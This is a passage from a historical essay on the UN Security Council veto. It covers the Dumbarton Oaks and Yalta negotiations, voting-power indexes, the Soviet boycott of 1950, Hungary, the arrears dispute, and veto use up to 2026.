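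The imbalance was even greater under the rule that the Americans and British defended at Dumbarton Oaks. A permanent member accused of aggression would have lost its vote, but the other four would have kept their vetoes. The United States would have been safe from sanctions as long as Britain, France or China was willing to veto them. The Soviet Union would have needed a veto from one of those three or from the United States. Although the rule applied equally to all five members, it would have exposed the Soviet Union to far more danger than the United States.

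Stalin's complaint to Roosevelt about prejudice against the Soviet Union had some basis, even if his own conduct had earned much of the distrust. He made a similar complaint in June 1946 to Trygve Lie, the first UN Secretary-General, who had urged him to use the veto with discretion. Stalin agreed that nobody should abuse it, but asked what else the British and Americans expected if they used their majority to dominate the Soviet Union.

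### Measuring voting power

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed measuring the power a voting rule gives each member by how often that member casts the deciding vote. Suppose the members vote yes one at a time. The deciding vote is the one that first meets the rule's requirements for passing the proposal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible voting orders in which that member casts the deciding vote.

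In the Council of 1945 a proposal needed all five permanent members and two of the six elected ones. An elected member therefore casts the deciding vote only if it comes seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one other elected member. The number of orders in which this happens is the product of three figures:

- 5 ways to choose the other elected member that comes earlier
- 6! = 720 ways to arrange the six members that come before
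- 4! = 24 ways to arrange the four members that come after

The product is 86,400. Eleven members can line up in 11! = 39,916,800 ways, so each elected member has an index of 86,400/39,916,800 = 1/462, or about 0.2 percent. The six elected members together have 6/462 = 1/77. The five permanent members share the remaining 76/77 equally, which gives each 76/385, or about 19.7 percent. By this measure, a permanent member has about 91 times the power of an elected member.

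If any seven votes had been enough to pass a resolution, each of the eleven members would have had a power index of 1/11, or 9.1 percent. The veto roughly doubled that figure for permanent members and divided it by 42 for elected members.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, uses combinations of votes instead of orders, counting those in which a proposal passes but would fail if one particular member switched from yes to no. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023) calculates it for today's Council of fifteen, where a proposal needs nine votes to pass. A permanent member is decisive when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which happens in 848 combinations. An elected member is decisive when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine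 elected members vote yes, which happens in 84. The counts for all fifteen members add up to 5,080, so a permanent member has 16.7 percent of the total, and the ten elected members together have slightly less, at 1.65 percent each.

The same methods give these shares for a single member of the old Council and the present one:

| | Eleven members (1945) | Fifteen members (today) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent member, Shapley-Shubik | 19.7% | 19.6% |
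| Elected member, Shapley-Shubik | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Permanent member, Banzhaf | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Elected member, Banzhaf | 1.59% | 1.65% |

A permanent member is far more powerful than an elected one by both the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indexes, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the index used. Today's ratio is about 105 to 1 by the Shapley-Shubik index, which treats all orders of voting as equally likely, and about 10 to 1 by the Banzhaf index, which treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. The enlargement of 1965 raised an elected member's share of power by one index and lowered it by the other.

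Rushdi and Rushdi also show that the veto is equivalent to a system of unequal votes. Today's Council would reach the same decisions if each permanent member had seven votes, each elected member had one, and a proposal needed 39 of the 45 votes. In the Council of 1945, each permanent member would have had five votes, and a proposal would have needed 27 of the 31. If one permanent member refused, all the others together would have had only 26.

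These calculations treat every vote as a yes or a no, although in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. They also omit abstention by parties to a dispute and pressure from outside the Council. A high index can give a false impression of control, because a permanent member can block any substantive proposal but cannot pass one without the other four and some elected members.

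Neither index accounts for which members are allies, which is the most serious omission for judging whether the veto was a concession. Both give the United States and the Soviet Union exactly the same power because the two countries had the same rights under the rules. Shapley and Shubik designed their index to judge rules before anyone knows how members will line up. In 1945 the governments had a fairly good idea of how members would line up, so the veto was worth more to Moscow, which could expect fewer allies, than to Washington.

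### The dispute over who originated the veto

Writers disagree about which governments were most responsible for the veto and for the UN as a whole. The journalist Edward Epstein, whom James quotes, called the veto "mainly an American invention" that people later blamed on Stalin because the Soviets used it so often. A history published by Grove Atlantic calls the UN as a whole "mainly an American idea" and says its structure closely follows American wartime plans. Roberts, however, argues that the UN was "at least as much a Soviet creation" as a British and American one, citing the veto above all. Thomas Weiss and Giovanna Küle, writing for E-International Relations, say the veto was necessary to secure both American and Soviet participation. James prefers the term "multiple parentage".

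The dates support James. Shtein's paper is dated 16 December 1943, and the American plan, which included four-power unanimity as one option, went to Roosevelt on 29 December. Neither government had yet shown the other its proposals on voting. Both papers came within a month of the Tehran conference, where Roosevelt had described four policemen acting together. That idea is close to a rule that all four must agree.

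A narrower debate concerns the American retreat on voting by parties to a dispute. In *Nationalism in America's UN Policy, 1944–1945*, Campbell (1973) argues that American nationalists gradually wore down Secretary of State Hull's plan for a more universal organization. In reply, Nelson stresses how unsettled American policy was. On 14 August 1944, a majority of the American group rejected a compromise on abstention. Three days later, the group put forward several voting options, which differed, among other things, on whether parties to a dispute should abstain from enforcement decisions.

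The two historians also disagree about why the Americans did not raise the matter at Dumbarton Oaks until 28 August. Nelson took the delay as a sign that they had not made up their minds. Campbell (1974), in *US Motives in the Veto Power*, replied that Hull was briefing Senate leaders on the new position on 25 August and that a weekend came before the 28th.

The few days' delay bears on whether the Americans later made a real concession. If they had firmly agreed that no state should vote in its own case, they gave up a principle when they let permanent members vote on enforcement. If they were divided from the start, Stalin's refusal mainly helped one American faction defeat another. Their actual position seems to have been between the two. Stettinius and Roosevelt pressed the principle on Gromyko for weeks, so by then it was American policy, but it was recent and had opponents inside the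 delegation. Some Americans later forgot they had held it. Nelson points out that Joseph Grew and Harley Notter, two State Department members of the group, afterwards wrote, incorrectly, that the United States had always favored letting parties to a dispute vote on sanctions.

### What the Western powers conceded to Moscow

The Americans and British wanted a veto anyway, so they did not grant the veto itself to bring the Soviet Union in. This reasoning does not apply to the veto's extension to enforcement in a permanent member's own disputes.

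In September 1944, with the Dumbarton Oaks talks deadlocked, some members of the American group wanted to accept the Soviet rule. According to Nelson, they warned that adjourning without agreement might end the movement for an international organization, and that the Senate was unlikely ever to accept a limit on the American vote in disputes involving the United States. They also warned that a break with Moscow might delay Soviet entry into the war against Japan and leave the West facing a dominant Soviet Union in Europe and heavy arms spending. Ten others in the group feared that an unlimited veto would drive away the Dominions and the Latin American republics.

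The Senate comes up in only one of these warnings, and most of the others stem from fear of a break with Moscow. The timing also suggests that the Americans were responding to Moscow. Until the Soviets refused, the American and British governments held that no party to a dispute should vote on it at any stage. By December Roosevelt was offering a formula that let a permanent member vote on sanctions against itself. His remarks to senators the next month, which Stettinius noted in his diary, show that he expected to give way. This was a concession to the Soviet Union, though an easy one to make, because it also protected the United States and Britain.

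The State Department also widened the veto in ways that had less to do with Moscow. Under the compromise drafted on 13 September, any decision without a specified voting rule would have needed only seven votes, from any members. By 15 November, Nelson finds, the American draft applied the veto to all such decisions. He traces only one later change to Soviet objections. Roosevelt's formula of 5 December would have required parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council judged whether a regional organization was compatible with the United Nations, but by 8 January the Americans had dropped this requirement. This may be the small drafting change that Stettinius mentioned to Stalin at Yalta.

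The clearest concession to Moscow was giving Ukraine and White Russia their own Assembly seats, a matter separate from the veto. No Western government wanted this, and the Americans agreed only because Stalin asked. The two seats gave the Soviet Union three of the Assembly's 51 votes and made the two republics eligible for election to the Security Council. Ukraine won a seat there for 1948 and 1949, which gave Moscow a second vote in the Council, though elected members have no veto.

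## The argument that the veto kept the Soviet Union in and the United Nations alive

In September 1944, with the Dumbarton Oaks talks deadlocked over voting, Jan Smuts sent Churchill a telegram about the Soviet demand. Churchill (1944) forwarded the telegram to Roosevelt in *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*. Smuts had at first found the demand absurd, but he now thought Moscow saw it as a test of whether its allies trusted it or still considered it an "outlaw and Pariah". If they formed an organization without Russia, he wrote, Russia would become the center of a rival group, and the world would be "heading for World War 3".

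Smuts admitted that the rule could prevent action that was "wise or even necessary", and he wanted the powers to review it once they had learned to trust one another. "I do not defend it, I dislike it," he wrote, but he would not sacrifice future peace over it. He was wrong to think that unanimity would stop Russia from doing things that Britain and the United States disapproved of, because a veto can block action by the Council but not a permanent member's use of its own army.

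Later defenders of the veto have mostly argued along the same lines. Their argument has four premises:

- Without a veto, the Council would have acted against the Soviet Union.
- The Soviet Union would then have left, or the other members would have expelled it.
- Soviet membership was worth what the veto cost.
- Nothing else would have kept the Soviet Union in.

The argument depends on all four. The Korean War is the closest test of what the Council would have done if the Soviet Union had lacked a veto.

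### The Soviet boycott of 1950

The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the Nationalist government, by then on Taiwan, kept China's seat at the UN. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, asked the Council to exclude the Nationalists. The Council refused, and he walked out. According to the United Nations survey, he missed every meeting from 17 January until 1 August.

North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea on 25 June. That day the Council called on North Korea to withdraw, and on 27 June it recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. In July it asked the countries sending troops to put them under American command. A Soviet veto would have blocked all three resolutions.

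The resolution of 27 June received exactly seven votes, the minimum it needed to pass. Without a veto in the Charter, it would have passed even if Malik had attended and voted against it, and the Council would still have acted against a Soviet ally.

The Soviet government called the decisions illegal because two permanent members had been absent, the Soviet Union and what it considered the real government of China. It also argued that the Nationalist vote did not count, which left only six valid votes. In Soviet News' *Statement by the Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (1950), the deputy minister complained that the Council had not first tried to reconcile the two sides. Other members replied that an absence, like an abstention, did not block a decision. Moscow had had some warning of this in 1946, when Gromyko walked out during a dispute over Soviet troops in Iran and the Council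 went on without him, though some members justified its decisions then as merely procedural.

The Soviet Union's turn to preside over the Council came in August. Time reported that a Soviet second secretary telephoned the Secretary-General's office and read out, in Russian, a note from Malik announcing that he was taking the chair. The Nationalists still had their seat, so the boycott had failed in its stated aim. Malik vetoed further resolutions on Korea, and the Western governments took their proposals to the Assembly.

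When Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia, asked why the Soviet Union had stayed away from the Council, Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague* gave four reasons: to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the folly of American policy on the Chinese seat, to deprive the Council's decisions of legal force, and to leave the Americans free to commit more follies with their majority. He claimed to have achieved all four, since America was now losing prestige in Korea and neglecting Europe. Malik had gone back, he wrote, to expose American aggression and to stop the Americans from hiding it behind the Council's flag. He added that the Soviet Union might leave the Council and return again, depending on the international situation.

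In the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, the historians Donggil Kim and William Stueck disagree about this letter. Donggil Kim takes it as evidence that Stalin wanted the United States to get entangled in Korea and stayed away from the Council so that it would authorize American intervention. He points out that North Korea was still winning in late August, so Stalin had little need to make excuses. Stueck thinks Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally. In April Stalin had told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that the Americans were unlikely to intervene, and in June he had kept Malik away against the advice of his aides. Stueck's interpretation also fits the fact that Stalin dated the walkout to 27 June, more than five months late, which makes a protest about China look like a plan for Korea.

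Whatever Stalin's motives for staying away from the Council, his reasons for returning support the case for the veto. He could have denounced American policy from the Assembly, but to stop the Americans from acting in the Council's name he needed a veto, and Malik had to be present to use it. The Soviet Union never again stayed away from the Council for months.

But the Korean War also counts against the claim that Moscow would have left. The Soviet Union kept its membership even after the Council backed a war against a Soviet ally. Even during the boycott, in May 1950, Stalin received Trygve Lie in Moscow to discuss a peace plan. According to *A League of Their Own*, the Soviets liked Lie's ideas for regular Council meetings and a UN army but not his proposal to reduce the veto.

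### Hungary

In November 1956 the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in the Council, so other governments turned to the Assembly, which voted 50 to 8 to call on the Soviet Union to withdraw its forces. In December the Assembly condemned the Soviet government. The Soviet Union kept its troops in Hungary and remained a member of the UN.

Stalin's successors faced the kind of hostile world opinion that he had complained about at Yalta, but they stayed in the United Nations. Defenders of the veto can reply that condemnation was easy to bear because the veto ensured that the Security Council could not follow it with sanctions.

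That is true of sanctions ordered by the Council. But the Assembly, where no state has a veto, could have recommended sanctions and did not. Few governments wanted to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary or give up trade with it. A Council without a veto would probably have condemned the Soviet Union and tried to investigate. It might have ordered a limited embargo, but it would hardly have gone to war. Expulsion would have been a more realistic danger without the veto, because it would have required little of the other members, as it had in 1939.

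### The demand for three secretaries-general

The UN's executive caused Moscow a different problem. In July 1960 the Council sent a force to the newly independent Congo, where the army had mutinied and Belgian troops had intervened. The Soviet Union voted for the first resolutions. Richard Gardner, an American diplomat in charge of UN policy, suggests in *The Soviet Union and the United Nations* that it expected the force only to keep the Belgians out. He was hardly neutral, but his account of what followed is plausible. UN troops took control of the main airfields, which also kept Soviet personnel out, and Moscow turned against the operation.

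In September the Assembly endorsed the Congo policy of the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, by 70 votes to none, according to Time's *United Nations The Bad Loser*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the session and proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. He explained his reasoning to the Egyptian president, Nasser, according to the Wilson Center's *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960). He said that the Americans were running the UN as "a branch of the State Department" and would never tolerate a Secretary-General who served socialist interests, but that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally. Nasser shared some of his complaints about the Congo but pointed out that Hammarskjöld had acted under powers the Council had given him.

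Each of the three would have had a veto. Gardner saw the plan as an attempt to gain the control over UN operations that the Soviet Union had failed to get through its veto in the Council.

On 3 October Khrushchev told the Assembly that if Hammarskjöld lacked the courage to resign, the Soviet Union would "draw the necessary conclusions". Hammarskjöld (1960) answered that afternoon in *Svarstal till Nikita Chrusjtjov*, saying that the smaller countries, rather than the big powers, needed the UN for their protection. He argued that if he resigned, Moscow would refuse to elect a single successor, leaving the organization without an effective executive. He therefore said he would stay for as long as the smaller countries wished, and the delegates gave him an ovation.

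In this fight, the veto let Moscow block the appointment of a new Secretary-General, but not remove the one in office or direct his work. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961. Papers Past's *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped* reported that the Soviet delegation offered the next month to accept one temporary head. The post went to U Thant of Burma. The Soviet Union had lost a long public fight over who ran the organization, but it remained a member.

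### The arrears dispute

Moscow also refused to pay for the Congo force and for an earlier force the UN had sent to the Suez area in 1956. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that falls two full years behind in its contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly. No permanent member can veto the use of this rule. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the costs of both forces were expenses of the organization, which members must share.

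By late 1964 the Soviet debt had reached $52.6 million, according to Time's *United Nations Red Green or Yellow*. The United States threatened to demand that the Assembly apply Article 19, and to cut its own contributions, then 37 percent of the UN's operating budget, if the members refused. Khrushchev had already told U Thant in Moscow that the Soviet Union would leave the UN if it lost its Assembly vote, Papers Past's *Debt To U.N* reported. The Soviet Union later spoke more vaguely of "reviewing its attitude toward the United Nations".

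Khrushchev fell from power that October, and his successors still refused to pay. At the end of November, Gromyko, now foreign minister, had lunch with the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1964), Gromyko said the Soviet Union did not want a confrontation and could accept a special fund to which all members would contribute. But he insisted that the Assembly carry on with its normal work, and said it would be a "disassembly" if it put off political questions. Rusk replied that letting the Soviet Union vote in the meantime would prejudge the dispute.

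To avoid a showdown, the Assembly took only decisions that nobody objected to, and it got little done. According to the summary in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*, American resolve gave way over the following months. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, warned that his government risked destroying an organization it had helped create, and Canada and Britain withdrew their support.

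*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* recommended retreat in July 1965. Rusk and Stevenson were convinced that the Assembly would no longer back them. Rusk proposed to leave the Soviet and French debts on the books, since France had also refused to pay, and to let the Assembly resume normal business. In return, he wanted the United States to claim the same freedom as the other great powers to withhold payment for major activities that it opposed. In August the new American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, announced that his government would not block the Assembly's return to normal business.

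This was the clearest Soviet threat to leave in any of these conflicts, and it was over a vote in the Assembly. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have carried it out. The threat suggests that the Soviet Union might also have walked out of a Council in which others could order sanctions against it, since sanctions would have been a far greater danger. Yet the other members wanted to keep the Soviet Union in, so they declined to apply a rule that it could not veto. They might have been just as cautious in a Council without a veto, at least when the Soviet Union was accused.

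### Bodies in which Moscow had no veto

Moscow's record in other international organizations is mixed. The League's unanimity rule had not saved it from expulsion. Gardner lists several of the bodies below, as they stood in 1964:

- International Monetary Fund and World Bank: the Soviet Union attended the founding conference at Bretton Woods in 1944 but joined neither.
- General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade: it never joined this agreement on trade rules.
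- Food and Agriculture Organization: it never joined.
- International Civil Aviation Organization: it stayed out until 1970.
- World Health Organization: it joined in 1948, announced its withdrawal in 1949 and came back in 1957.
- UNESCO and the International Labour Organization: it stayed out of both until 1954.

Stalin's government stayed out of most bodies in which it had no veto. But it ran a closed socialist economy, which gave it other reasons to avoid a monetary fund or a trade agreement, and Gardner himself attributes most of these absences to Moscow's wish to keep its economic freedom of action. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors joined or rejoined several of the other bodies without getting a veto.

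The health organization is the most useful comparison, because the Soviet Union left and then returned under the same voting rules, after its government's view of the organization had changed. But these bodies, like UNRRA, could not order sanctions or authorize force, so they are a poor guide to how the Soviet Union would have behaved in a Security Council without a veto.

### What Soviet membership produced

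Smuts hoped above all to prevent a rival bloc and a third world war. A rival bloc formed even though the leading states on both sides sat together in the UN. The United States and its allies founded NATO in 1949, and the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. No third world war followed, but fear of nuclear weapons explains that at least as well as shared UN membership does.

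Some smaller results are easier to trace. The Soviet Union supported the Council's first decision to send troops to the Congo, and 3,500 had arrived within a week, by 20 July 1960. Moscow soon regretted its vote, but by then the force was in place.

Cyprus is a stronger case. When fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, the United States preferred a British or NATO force. The Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, would accept only a UN force, and the Council approved one on 4 March 1964 with the Soviet Union voting in favor. The Council might have created the same force without a Soviet member, but Makarios wanted to keep NATO out and would have had less reason to trust a UN that did not include NATO's main opponent.

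Soviet and American diplomats also used the UN to settle matters between themselves. In 1963 they agreed on an Assembly resolution against placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space. A treaty with the same ban followed in January 1967, and Goldberg played a large part in the negotiations. The two governments could probably have negotiated it outside the UN, as they had a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. In 1966 U Thant announced that he would step down, and all five permanent members asked him to stay, five years after Moscow had tried to abolish his office. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both governments argued their cases in the Council and replied to appeals from U Thant, though Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the crisis mainly by writing to each other.

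The Soviet Union gave little to the UN's practical work. Gardner reports that in 1964 it contributed $4 million of the nearly $150 million that governments gave to two UN development programs, and that it paid in rubles, which the UN struggled to spend. In 1963 it supplied 90 of the programs' 2,634 experts.

Gardner argued that the UN could grow stronger without Soviet cooperation, as it had in Korea, the Congo and the Middle East. But the Council could act in Korea only because Malik was absent, and the Soviet Union initially voted for the Congo operation. A UN without the Soviet Union would also have been a different organization. Neutral governments such as India and Egypt had joined a body that included both sides in the Cold War, and some might have reconsidered staying in one that the United States dominated.

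So Soviet membership had modest benefits. Whether they justified the veto depends on how much the Council would have achieved without it. The example of Hungary suggests that the Council would have achieved less against the Soviet Union than critics of the veto often suppose.

### Other reasons to stay

Roberts writes that the veto system kept the Soviet Union from leaving the United Nations. He offers this as a conclusion to his history and does not test it against the several other explanations.

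Membership gave the Soviet Union a permanent seat, three votes in the Assembly and a world audience. In 1960 Khrushchev called the UN "useful and necessary" because it brought together all the states that had to negotiate over the dangers of war. The audience was becoming friendlier. The UN grew to 99 members in 1960 and 115 by late 1964, and many of the new members were former colonies whose support Moscow wanted. Khrushchev told Nasser that the Americans no longer had an obedient majority, and that Asian, African and socialist countries now outnumbered them. Gardner noticed that Soviet publications had stopped complaining about "automatic majorities" for the West.

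These attractions were much weaker in the UN's first decade, when the Soviet Union had prestige and a platform but could expect to lose almost every contested vote in the Assembly. If the veto ever kept it from leaving, it probably did so in those years.

The Soviet Union's continued membership is weak evidence by itself that the veto kept it in, because hardly any state leaves the UN, with or without a veto. Only Indonesia has announced its withdrawal, in January 1965, and it had returned by September 1966. South Africa had no veto and remained a member even after the Assembly shut out its delegation in 1974 and the Council imposed an arms embargo on it in 1977.

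But South Africa and Indonesia could expect to fare far worse outside the UN than the Soviet Union, which had a huge army, nuclear weapons from 1949 and a bloc of allies. The great powers that left the League are a closer comparison, but they also complicate the argument. Japan, Germany and Italy could each block most League decisions with their vote, and they left anyway. Their departures show that a veto does not keep a state in an organization once it has decided on conquest and no longer cares what the other members think.

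Better evidence comes from how the Soviet Union reacted when others tried to limit its power to block action. It resisted Lie's proposal in 1950. In July 1964, during the arrears dispute, it sent a note to other UN members insisting that only the Security Council could control peacekeeping, which would have made every operation subject to the Soviet veto. It had accepted defeats in the Assembly for years, but it threatened to leave when it faced losing its vote there. A Council able to order sanctions against it by majority vote would have been a greater threat than any of these. The Soviet Union had few friends in the UN in the late 1940s, and faced with such a Council it would very likely have stayed out or left.

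The UN would probably have survived without the Soviet Union, but as an American-led organization closer to a wartime alliance than to the body that the powers had promised in Moscow in 1943. The League continued to exist on paper until 1946 after expelling the Soviet Union, though it did little about security. Unlike the League, a UN without the Soviet Union would have had the United States as a member, and the war in Korea showed that it could still organize military action.

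## The charge that the veto paralysed collective security

The veto's critics often accept that it helped keep the Soviet Union in the UN, but object that an organization founded to stop aggression could not act when the aggressor was one of its five most powerful members, or a friend of one. New Zealand had feared this at San Francisco. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the New York research group Security Council Report, says careless use of the veto has hindered the Council in several major crises and caused "enormous human suffering".

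The charge of paralysis covers several different failures, and the veto is not equally to blame for all of them:

- The Council votes on a proposal and a veto defeats it.
- A government drops a proposal, or never drafts it, because it expects a veto.
- The Council has no armed forces of its own, although Article 43 of the Charter provided for them.

### How often the permanent members have used the veto

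Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a handbook on the Council's procedure, keep a running count. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present*, give these totals for 7 April 2026:

| | On membership applications | On peace and security | Total | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 51 | 105 | 156 | 114 | 42 |
| United States | 7 | 87 | 94 | 67 | 27 |
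| Britain | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 20 | 22 | 3 | 19 |
| France | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 260 | 320 | 232 | 88 |

These 320 vetoes defeated 265 proposals, because two or three members sometimes vetoed the same proposal. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft on Iran, and on 30 October Russia vetoed one on Western Sahara. That brings Russia's total to 158 vetoes and China's to 23.

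Some tallies for the end of October are higher, at 164 for the Soviet Union and Russia, 95 for the United States and 32 for Britain. This is probably because compilers differ in how they treat votes on single paragraphs and secret ballots on the choice of a Secretary-General. The UN's list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, marks such cases with an asterisk.

Nearly a fifth of all vetoes, and a third of the Soviet and Russian ones, blocked a state's admission to the UN. Most were cast in the UN's first ten years, when each side in the Cold War refused to admit the other's candidates. The Soviet Union needed its veto to block them, and sometimes used it several times against the same country, as with Italy and Japan. The United States and its friends could block candidates by withholding their votes, so their refusals do not appear in the table. A bargain in 1955 admitted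 sixteen states at once. Security Council Report gives lower Soviet figures for the Cold War, 96 vetoes with 37 on membership, but these are too low to fit its own total of 155.

The Soviet Union cast about 100 of its 114 vetoes before 1966. The United States cast none until 17 March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft on Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), and then cast 67 in twenty years. Decolonization had changed the UN's membership, and the United States could no longer count on enough votes to defeat a resolution it disliked. It used its veto most often to protect Israel.

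Britain and France have not used the veto since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution that condemned the US invasion of Panama. China has come to use its veto more often. According to Security Council Report, all fifteen vetoes it cast between 2007 and the end of 2025 were cast jointly with Russia.

### Proposals that never reached a vote

Sometimes the threat of a veto is enough to make a government withdraw or weaken a proposal. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto" or "hidden veto". Nobody has a reliable count of these cases, because the Council usually publishes a draft only when its sponsors expect it to pass.

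States have avoided Council votes that they expected a permanent member to veto since the Council's early years. The United Nations survey of early practice mentions meetings in 1947 and 1948 at which members did not vote on an applicant because they foresaw a veto. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authority, since it expected Russia, and perhaps China, to refuse. The UN's list of vetoes includes none on the fighting during the American war in Vietnam, only American vetoes of Vietnam's later applications for membership. The Council put the war on its agenda in February 1966 and then dropped it, partly because members expected a veto.

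Security Council Report also lists Rwanda among the cases where the threat of a veto prevented meaningful action, but this is doubtful. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide, the Council voted unanimously to withdraw most of its peacekeepers. The United States and others did not want to send troops, and even if the Council had decided by majority, it would still have needed countries willing to send them.

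The published count of vetoes can overstate the veto's effect as well as understate it. Sponsors sometimes put a draft to the vote knowing it will fail, to make a rival cast an embarrassing veto. Russia told the Assembly in 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council". Russia had just vetoed aid deliveries into Syria and so had an interest in this explanation, but all sides do use the tactic.

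The count also leaves out some negative votes. As the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains, a permanent member's vote against a draft is generally not a veto if the draft lacked the required number of votes anyway. For example, in the second draft on Western Sahara on 30 October 2026, Russia proposed extending the UN mission there for a year. The draft got three votes in favor, six short of the nine it needed, with eleven abstentions and only the United States against.

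### The forces of Article 43

In 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, which represents the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, to work out principles for the agreements under which states were to supply the Council with forces. The committee reported in April 1947 that its members agreed on many points but not on the main ones.

The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equal forces of each kind. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, so that the United States could give mostly ships and planes and another country mostly infantry. Equal contributions would have limited the force in each category to what the weakest of the five could supply. The Soviets also wanted the troops to stay in their own countries until needed and go home soon after an operation, while the Western powers wanted to keep some at bases abroad. In the summer of 1948 the committee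 told the Council that it could make no further progress, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

The veto contributed to this failure. The committee worked by unanimity, and under the Yalta formula any permanent member could have vetoed an agreement. But a majority vote would not have produced the force the founders had in mind, because no state had to supply troops until it had ratified its own agreement. A majority could have assembled a force from the United States and its friends, and those governments created much the same thing outside the UN when they founded NATO in 1949.

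The Council has no army of its own, so it asks or authorizes willing states to fight under their own command, as it did over Korea and over Kuwait in 1990. For peacekeeping, it borrows troops with the consent of the governments concerned. Collective security would therefore depend on states volunteering troops even if there were no veto.

### Hungary, Afghanistan, Ukraine and Gaza

On 4 November 1956, the day its tanks moved into Budapest, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that would have called on it to withdraw its forces from Hungary.

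In late December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. Fifty-two countries asked the Council to meet, and on 7 January 1980 thirteen of its fifteen members voted for a draft that deplored the intervention and called for foreign troops to leave. Only the Soviet Union and East Germany voted against, and the Soviet vote was a veto. A week later the Assembly passed a similar resolution by 104 votes to 18. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

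Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a resolution deploring it the next day. Eleven members voted in favor, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 2 March the Assembly deplored the aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In September Russia vetoed a condemnation of the referendums it was holding in occupied parts of Ukraine. In February 2025 the Council adopted an American text calling for a swift end to the war, after Russia vetoed two European amendments, one of which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity.

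The United States used its veto to protect its ally Israel during the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Between 18 October 2023 and 18 September 2025 it vetoed six draft resolutions on the war, most of them calling for a ceasefire. It also vetoed a Russian amendment and Palestine's application for membership. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts, in October 2023 and March 2024. The last of these American vetoes came at the Council's 10,000th meeting, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list.

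The drafts on Hungary, Afghanistan and Ukraine would have condemned the invasion and called for withdrawal, as the Assembly then did, but none would have ordered sanctions or force. So in these cases the veto deprived the victims of a statement by the Council, which has more legal weight than one by the Assembly, but it did not block enforcement.

That is not a complete defence of the veto, however. The sponsors knew a veto was coming, so they wrote drafts that would attract as many votes as possible and isolate the invader. Under a different voting rule, they might have asked for more.

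### Whether a majority would have acted

The Assembly first debated this question in the autumn of 1946, when the Council was less than a year old. By 1 December governments had submitted six rival resolutions on the veto, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. A subcommittee met five times but could not agree on a resolution. On 13 December the Assembly adopted an Australian text, after removing a paragraph that seemed to blame the Council's members for their record. The resolution "earnestly requests" the permanent members to ensure that the veto does not keep the Council from deciding promptly.

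Connally, speaking for the United States, attributed the Council's troubles to "the growing pains of a new organization". In this debate he also warned of war if the Council decided against a determined permanent member.

The request had little effect. The Council passed it to a committee of experts, which made no recommendations. In April 1949 the Assembly tried again. It listed decisions that the Council should treat as procedural and asked the permanent members to agree on when they would hold back their vetoes. The five met twice that October. According to the United Nations survey, the American president of the Council then announced that agreement was impossible because the Soviet Union had not changed its position. The five had agreed only to consult one another before important decisions.

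Connally's warning is persuasive about military force. If the Council had ordered members to drive the Soviet army out of Budapest, any government that obeyed would have been at war with a nuclear power. But the Council can also take milder measures. The League's sanctions on Italy did not lead to war, and neither did the heavy sanctions that Western governments placed on Russia in 2022. His argument supports a veto over the use of force much more strongly than one over investigations, condemnations or trade embargoes.

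The charge also assumes that a majority would have chosen to fight. Without Article 43 agreements, the Council could only have invited its members to fight, and few would have accepted. A majority vote would more realistically have led to something between war and inaction.

The Council of February 2022 gives a rough idea of what might have happened without the veto. Under today's voting rule, a resolution ordering sanctions on Russia would still have needed nine votes. Eleven members voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine. Six of them, the United States, Britain, France, Albania, Ireland and Norway, imposed their own sanctions, while Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, Kenya and Mexico did not. At least three of those five would have had to vote for sanctions they were unwilling to impose themselves. Some might have agreed to a narrow ban on arms sales, but broad economic sanctions would probably have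 failed.

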